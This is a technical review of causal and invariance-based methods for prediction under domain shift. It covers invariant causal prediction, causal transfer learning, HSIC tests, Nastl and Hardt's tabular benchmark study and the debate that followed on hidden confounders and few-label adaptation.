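The strongest evidence comes from yeast. The data record the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one domain and the deletion strains as the other. They held out the strains needed to check the predictions, and excluded any strain that lacked the target gene, because deleting that gene is an intervention on the target. A predicted effect of gene A on gene B counted as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range.

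The method found eight effects that the researchers could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and none of the four alternative methods had more than two correct among its top eight. Eight is a small number, however, and the check also counts indirect effects. With a looser requirement for model fit, the method found 21 effects, of which nine were correct, still far better than guessing.

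The education data contain 13 attributes for each of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree, and the two domains were pupils living less than 10 miles from a four-year college and those living farther away. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of attributes. Only two attributes had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. Higher test scores made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

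Nobody knows the true causes here, so this example is an illustration rather than a test. The example also assumes that distance has no direct effect on earning a degree. Bhattacharya and Linton questioned this assumption in the published discussion, because labour economists routinely assume that distance affects college attendance.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. In his example, X₂ and X₄ are the direct causes of Y, and X₅ is an indirect cause that acts through X₄. If none of the observed domains intervenes on X₄, then both {X₂, X₄} and {X₂, X₅} are invariant, and the data can't show which is right. In a new domain that does intervene on X₄, only the first set is sure to remain invariant. Dawid argued that only strong additional assumptions could justify expecting an invariance found in the observed domains to persist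 in an entirely new one.

Peters and colleagues conceded that their presentation may have been confusing, and restated the theorem. If a set of features is invariant across any larger collection of domains that includes the observed ones, then the method's output is a subset of that set with probability at least 1 − α. In Dawid's example, the output contains at most X₂, which belongs to both candidate sets.

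This answers the objection for discovering causes, but it helps less with prediction, because X₂ alone may predict poorly and the theorem does not show which of the larger sets to use. More varied domains only partly solve this. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under two conditions on the domains, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the causal parents of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects. The parents are then the smallest invariant set, but there can be many larger ones.

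### Causal transfer learning

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, including Peters and Schölkopf, adapted the idea to prediction. They assume covariate shift only for a subset of the features, the invariant set, rather than for all of them. Once they have found such a subset, they can apply any covariate shift method to it, such as reweighting.

Their search also fits a regression for every subset of features and compares the residuals across domains. Among the subsets that pass this comparison, it chooses the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training domains. The chosen subset may include features that are not causes of the target.

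For the comparison, they use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to test whether the residuals are independent of the domain. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, defines HSIC as the distance between the kernel mean embedding of two variables' joint distribution and the embedding of the distribution they would have if they were independent. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent (*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, 2016).

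Here the two variables are the residual R and the domain label K. The kernel for K is 1 if two examples come from the same domain and 0 otherwise. In its usual squared form, the criterion then becomes

HSIC(R, K) = Σₖ πₖ² ‖μₖ − μ‖²

where πₖ is domain k's share of the data, μₖ is the embedding of its residuals, and μ is the embedding of all residuals together. For two domains of equal size, this is one eighth of the squared MMD between their residuals.

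A subset passes if the test's p-value is above a threshold δ, which the researchers set at 0.05. As δ approaches zero, every subset passes and the method becomes ordinary pooling, which merges the training data and uses all features. The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. The full search took 0.07 seconds with six features and 1.6 seconds with ten, but was infeasible with 30. For larger problems, the researchers either preselect promising features or use a greedy search that adds or removes one feature at a time.

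In the blood marker example with g = 1 and g = 2, the empty set and {X} pass the invariance test, with errors of 2 and 1. Causal transfer learning therefore predicts from X, which has the lower error, while invariant causal prediction selects no variables.

The two methods differ most when the training domains are identical. Every subset of features then passes, including the empty set, so invariant causal prediction returns the empty set. Causal transfer learning keeps all the features, because they give the lowest error. If g is 1 at every training hospital, causal transfer learning uses the marker, and its error at a new hospital with g = −1 is 3.5. It can exclude a feature only if that feature's relationship to the target differs detectably between training domains. In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the search always selected every feature when the training domains were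 identical. When the domains included interventions on some of the non-causal features, it usually excluded the features that had been intervened on and kept the rest.

### Why the invariant predictor is optimal in the worst case

Let S be an invariant set, and let f_S be the predictor that outputs the average of Y given the features in S. Theorem 1 applies to all new domains in which the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same as in training. The other features may behave in any way. Among all predictors, f_S has the lowest worst-case squared error over these domains.

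To see why, take any other predictor f and any permitted domain Q. Let P be a second domain with the same joint distribution of Y and the features in S, but with the remaining features replaced by independent random noise. P is also permitted, because the relationship between S and Y has not changed. The remaining features contain no information about Y in P, so f cannot do better there than f_S. And f_S has the same error in P as in Q, because it ignores the noise. So for every permitted Q, there is a permitted P in which the error of f is at least as large as the error of f_S in Q. The worst-case error of f is therefore at least as large as that of f_S.

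The theorem depends on a very broad set of possible domains, including ones where a blood marker becomes pure noise or reverses its meaning, even if no real laboratory would produce such results. If g can only lie between 0.5 and 2, the all-feature predictor from the example is better in every domain, and therefore also in the worst case.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors in a version of the example with any number of causes. If g varies randomly between domains with mean zero, the invariant predictor's average error in new domains is no higher than pooling's. If the mean is not zero, this holds once g varies enough.

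Both results assume that the invariance extends to the new domain, which no test on the training data can check. HSIC can only test whether the relationship was stable among the training hospitals. Suppose a new hospital has a treatment that blocks the effect of exposure, so that Y = ε, while g is still 1. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 2, but the all-feature predictor's error is only 0.75, because the marker still reflects how ill the patient is. Predicting only from the target's causes can therefore be riskier when the target's own mechanism changes.

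### Simulations and a kernel alternative

An earlier method from Tübingen, introduced in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013), looks for a different kind of stability. Its motivating example is a blood test in which an expert labels thousands of cells from each patient. Each patient is a domain, and the aim is a classifier that works for new patients without retraining.

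Their method, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), transforms the features so that their distributions become similar across domains. It measures dissimilarity by the average squared distance between each domain's embedding and the mean of all N embeddings:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖²

DICA looks for a small number of components whose distributions differ little across domains while keeping the information about Y. It assumes that P(Y|X) is stable or varies smoothly with P(X). Causal transfer learning, by contrast, allows a feature's distribution to change as long as its relationship to the target stays the same. If one hospital has older patients than the others, DICA's objective favors discarding age, even if the risk at each age is the same everywhere.

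Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data. The simplest setting had three causes of the target, three other features whose relationship to it varied between domains, and 4,000 examples per domain. With more than four training domains, both the full and the greedy search found an invariant set and predicted better than pooling. With more than five, the full search did as well as a regression that used the true causes. In a harder setting with 15 features of each kind, greedy search was the most accurate, while DICA and pooling often did badly.

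These simulations show that the search can find an invariant set when one exists and the training domains are varied enough. They give little evidence of how often that happens in practice, because the researchers generated the data from a linear model in which the invariance also held in the test domain. The relationship between the full set of features and the target changed from domain to domain, a setting for which DICA is poorly suited.

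### Predicting the effect of gene deletions

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used the yeast data for a harder test. They predicted the activity of one gene from ten others, which they had preselected by regression. The two training domains were again the ordinary samples and the deletion strains. The test domain was a single held-out strain that lacked one of the ten predictor genes.

In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, so it should remain a useful predictor, and pooling worked well, as expected. In another 269 problems the deleted gene was correlated with the target but did not cause it. Pooling did poorly in these, and predicting the target's average activity worked comparatively well. Causal transfer learning gave reasonable predictions in both groups and performed about as well as a method given the true causes. DICA did about as well as predicting the average in both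 groups, so it did not use the predictive information in the causal problems.

The main advantage of causal transfer learning over pooling was avoiding large errors. In the non-causal problems, pooling did much worse than causal transfer learning for more genes than the reverse, whatever threshold the researchers set for "much worse". The data were real, and the researchers did not specify which genes were causes. But deleting a gene is an extreme intervention, and the researchers chose non-causal problems with very strong correlations to make the test difficult.

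The method did no better or worse than pooling on the School dataset, a standard benchmark in which each school is a domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest that the schools may not differ enough, and they expect the method to help mainly where domains differ strongly, as with the gene deletions.

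## The case for using every feature, and where the views part

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features do better in ordinary data such as the School records, where the domains are real groups and no researcher has intervened. They concluded that the best model using all features is also the best one for a new domain.

### Sixteen tasks with natural domains

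Each task is to predict a yes-or-no answer from a table, for example whether a person is unemployed or voted in a presidential election. Fourteen of the 16 tasks come from TableShift, an existing benchmark. The datasets range from about 8,000 records to almost six million. In the voting task the new domain is the American South, and in two intensive care tasks it is patients insured by Medicare.

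Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of every task using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, the models train on white respondents to a US health survey and predict for everyone else. The 25 features fall into these groups:

| Group | Rule | Diabetes features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
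| Arguably causal (17, including the 4 above) | Plausibly affects the target, even if the target may also affect it | Body mass index, income, diet, exercise |
| Anticausal (6) | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease |
| Other (2) | No clear causal link | State, survey year |

They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, and tuned each method separately for each group of features.

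### What the comparison found

On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, within error bars. On seven tasks, models that used only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer.

Using causal features also did not reduce the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. Models using all features had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy on seven tasks. Models using causal features had a smaller drop on one task, hospital mortality, where they just predicted the more common answer.

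The strict causal set is a weak baseline because it often leaves out almost every feature. In the intensive care tasks, it contains five of 7,491 features. The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison, and its results were much closer to those of the full feature set. On 15 tasks, the shift gaps of the two sets were indistinguishable. So the study is stronger evidence against keeping only undisputed causes than against dropping a few doubtful features.

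More surprisingly, adding anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had anticausal features. Used alone, the anticausal features predicted no better than a constant in the training domain on any of the five, and on two they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the best-known method that searches for invariance itself, learns a representation of the features for which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and four related methods, and none of the five did better on any of these tasks than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

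Nastl and Hardt could run invariant causal prediction on six tasks. It rejected every subset of features on four tasks and identified no causes on a fifth. On the sixth, predicting unemployment, it identified two causes, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt class the second as an effect of unemployment. The four rejections may mean that the target's mechanism differs between domains or that an important cause is missing, but with samples this large the test can also reject because of differences too small to matter for prediction.

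Nastl and Hardt trained a further 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed and added single features, and tried 500 random subsets on each of 14 tasks. Only one task, ASSISTments, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. That task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model was not given the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not favour causal prediction. Nastl and Hardt do not explain it, though they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

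They do not dispute the worst-case theorem, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They say supporters of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed.

They also suggest why using everything might work. If the domains are reweighted versions of one another and the weights depend only on the features, as under covariate shift, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain has the fewest errors in all. If the weights also depend on the answer, this holds only for clear cases. Suppose healthy people become twice as common relative to sick ones. A group with a 90% risk then has a risk of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82%, and "sick" is still the best guess. A group with a 60% risk drops to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8) = 43%, and the best guess becomes "healthy". The drop from 90% to 82% doesn't change which guess is most accurate, but it may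 matter to a doctor who relies on the stated risk.

### Are all the causes recorded, and is their effect stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features were not stable. They cite Nastl and Hardt's variable-by-variable plots of "concept shift", a change in the target's distribution given the features. Several features classed as causal have high values, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition in the public health insurance task. Many non-causal features have values near zero. Machlanski and colleagues infer that features were misclassified or that there were unrecorded confounders, and that the full models did better because they included stable non-causal features.

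The plots are weak evidence for this. Invariance concerns the target's distribution given all its causes together, and the distribution given only one cause can change even if every mechanism stays the same. Suppose that, at two hospitals, older patients have a 30% risk of a disease if they don't smoke and a 70% risk if they do. If half of the older patients smoke at the first hospital and a tenth at the second, their risk given age alone is 50% at the first and 34% at the second. If the plotted measure is computed for one variable at a time, as the breakdown suggests, age or race could have a high value even if the mechanism is stable.

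The same reasoning may explain the anticausal results. A feature that is unreliable on its own can still be useful when the model also uses the other features.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the causal predictor wins:

y = a x + s b·r + noise

They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal ones. In training s = 1, and in the new domain s = −1. If the noise and the components of r are independent with variance 1, the mean squared error in the new domain is 1 + 4‖b‖² for a model with all features and 1 + ‖b‖² for a model with x alone. But r is part of the equation that generates y, so r is also a cause in this simulation, and changing s changes the target's own mechanism, which invariant prediction assumes stays fixed. The simulation shows that dropping a feature helps if its effect reverses, whether or not the feature is a cause.

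Their better argument is that datasets rarely include every cause. Nastl and Hardt accept this and say that hidden confounders may affect their causal features.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, make hidden confounding the main explanation for the success of full models. One of them is Krikamol Muandet, who earlier helped develop DICA in Tübingen. A linear example shows the mechanism. Let U be the poverty of a hospital's district, which is the same for all its patients and varies between hospitals:

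- X = U + N
- Y = X − 2U + ε

U, N and ε are independent with variance 1. Within each hospital, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X. In the merged data of many hospitals, X and Y are uncorrelated, so X, the only recorded cause, does not help predict Y, and the error is 3. If the hospitals also record U, the error falls to 1. If they instead record a noisy proxy for U, with as much noise as signal, the error falls from 3 to 2.33 and the coefficient of X is positive again. The proxy could be average rent in the district, which need not affect anyone's health.

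One of Nastl and Hardt's results fits this. In the income task, accuracy in the new region fell when they removed marital status or insurance through an employer. They class neither as a cause of income, but suggest that both reflect a person's social and economic circumstances.

Reddy and colleagues reused the causal feature sets on tasks from TableShift. The average accuracies in the new domains, in per cent, were:

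| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalizes unequal errors across domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method does worst with the strict causal set. Of the other two sets, three of the five methods do slightly better with the one that leaves out the doubtful features. Each score is an average over five random, untuned settings of a method, so differences of a point or less mean little.

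Their evidence that P(Y|X) changes in these tasks needs correcting. They estimate the mutual information between the target Y and the domain E given the features, a measure of how much the domain reveals about the target once the features are known. On seven of eight tasks the estimate is about 2, but a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information. An exact identity gives a better figure from their other estimates:

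I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E)

This yields values between 0.02 and 0.42. The relationship between features and target does seem to change, but much less than the published numbers imply.

One of their theorems also claims too much. It implies that the features contain as much information about the target in the merged data as within the domains, but in the poverty example, X contains none in the merged data and some within every hospital. Reddy and colleagues repeat the theorem in *When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides that cites the work as *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a 2026 ICLR paper. The argument for recording stand-ins does not depend on the theorem.

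### How large is the shift?

Even if the causes are complete and stable, predicting from them alone works better than using every feature only when the other features become unreliable enough, as the blood marker example showed.

Nastl and Hardt found the same in simulations with causal, anticausal and spurious features and hidden confounders. They shifted one kind of variable at a time, by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Models using all features did best in the new domain, except when only the anticausal features shifted and the shift was strong. In that case, models using only the causal features did better.

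A benchmark can therefore favour full models simply because its shifts are mild. A model that uses a correlation may still gain from it if the correlation weakens in the new domain, but will probably lose if it reverses. Machlanski and colleagues link this point to a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, which discusses the reversal of spurious correlations as a condition on benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on two image datasets, one of wild animals and one of urban and non-urban scenes.

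Results are more mixed on image benchmarks than on tabular data. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, start from the finding that specialized methods often fail to beat ordinary training. They attribute this to having too few training domains to check the conditions that would guarantee success. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, report state-of-the-art accuracy on three image benchmarks. Their method uses HSIC to work out which of three kinds of invariance fits the data, instead of assuming one in advance.

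### Are there labelled examples from the new domain?

Invariant prediction and the correction methods use no labels from the new domain, but a hospital can often get a few dozen by confirming diagnoses. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how much causal knowledge helps when a few such labels are available.

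Their example has two causes of skin cancer, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. In the new domain, an extra amount t enters the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃, while X₄ responds to the disease as before. Models trained in the old domain then have these errors in the new one:

| Features used | Mean squared error |
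|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The full model is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, the model with the two causes and the stable symptom is best. The first row shows how causal discovery can go wrong. If the training hospitals differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone, and for large shifts that model is far worse than the full one.

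An analyst who doesn't know t can use labelled patients from the new domain to choose between the models. Kostin and colleagues work out how many this takes for linear regression. Let Δ be the difference in new-domain error between the best candidate and the next. Their procedure can exploit the list of candidates if, up to a constant,

Δ > log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled target examples)

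This also requires plenty of data from the old domain, a limited change in the feature distribution, a best candidate that is already close to the best linear predictor, and a target sample somewhat larger than the number of features.

The procedure splits the labelled target examples in half. It fits a new model on the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. It then uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into one weighted predictor, discards those too far from the combination, and repeats. If no candidate remains after the first step, it returns the model fitted to the target examples, so its guarantee is never worse than if it had ignored the old domain.

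Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples may require a margin proportional to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Ignoring constants, it would then take 625 labelled patients instead of 25 to distinguish two candidates separated by a margin of 0.04.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that with two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ labelled examples, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ, even with unlimited data from the old domain. But when two candidates are too similar for the sample to distinguish, choosing the worse one adds only Δ to the error. For longer lists of candidates, they leave open whether the logarithm is necessary.

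Kostin and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. The first is a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose sensors record the effects of known interventions. They trained on three domains and adapted to a fourth with an unseen intervention, using only candidate feature sets that were invariant across the training domains. The second is a network of ten human genes. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set there, so they gave the procedure all 512 possible sets, which is equivalent to having no causal knowledge. They present both experiments as support for the theory, but the gene experiment tests the selection procedure, and only the light tunnel experiment tests whether causal knowledge helps.

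### Failures the methods could prevent or flag

Nastl and Hardt name two medical cases where causal reasoning may be more useful than in their 16 tasks. In the first, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. Using the model's predictions to send them home would deprive them of that treatment.

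The automatic methods would probably all miss this problem. The patients' features are the same before and after the model goes into use, so comparing feature distributions would not reveal it. If all the hospitals follow the same policy, asthma also passes a test of invariance. Someone has to know how the hospitals treat asthma and realize that the model will change that treatment.

The second case is easier to detect. Models trained on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 lost much of their accuracy when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, because the recorded measurements changed. A test based on the MMD should detect such a change. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when researchers grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts defined by experts. This grouping makes the features more stable, which reduces the need to choose between them.

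Some changes can be detected only with labelled cases. The result on margins is encouraging here, because telling two models apart takes fewer labels when the difference between their errors is larger. A hospital that confirms a small random sample of diagnoses can therefore expect to find the largest failures first.

There is less evidence about large pretrained models. The earlier work on tabular foundation models and safety classifiers concerns only the detection of shifts. Kostin and colleagues come closer to testing causal selection, in an image experiment whose candidates are linear models on top of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. Most of the other evidence on whether causal features transfer better comes from tabular data. An expert can decide column by column what causes what in a table, but pixels and words are not already sorted into such variables. Neither Nastl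 and Hardt's comparison nor a search over subsets of features can therefore be applied directly to images or text.
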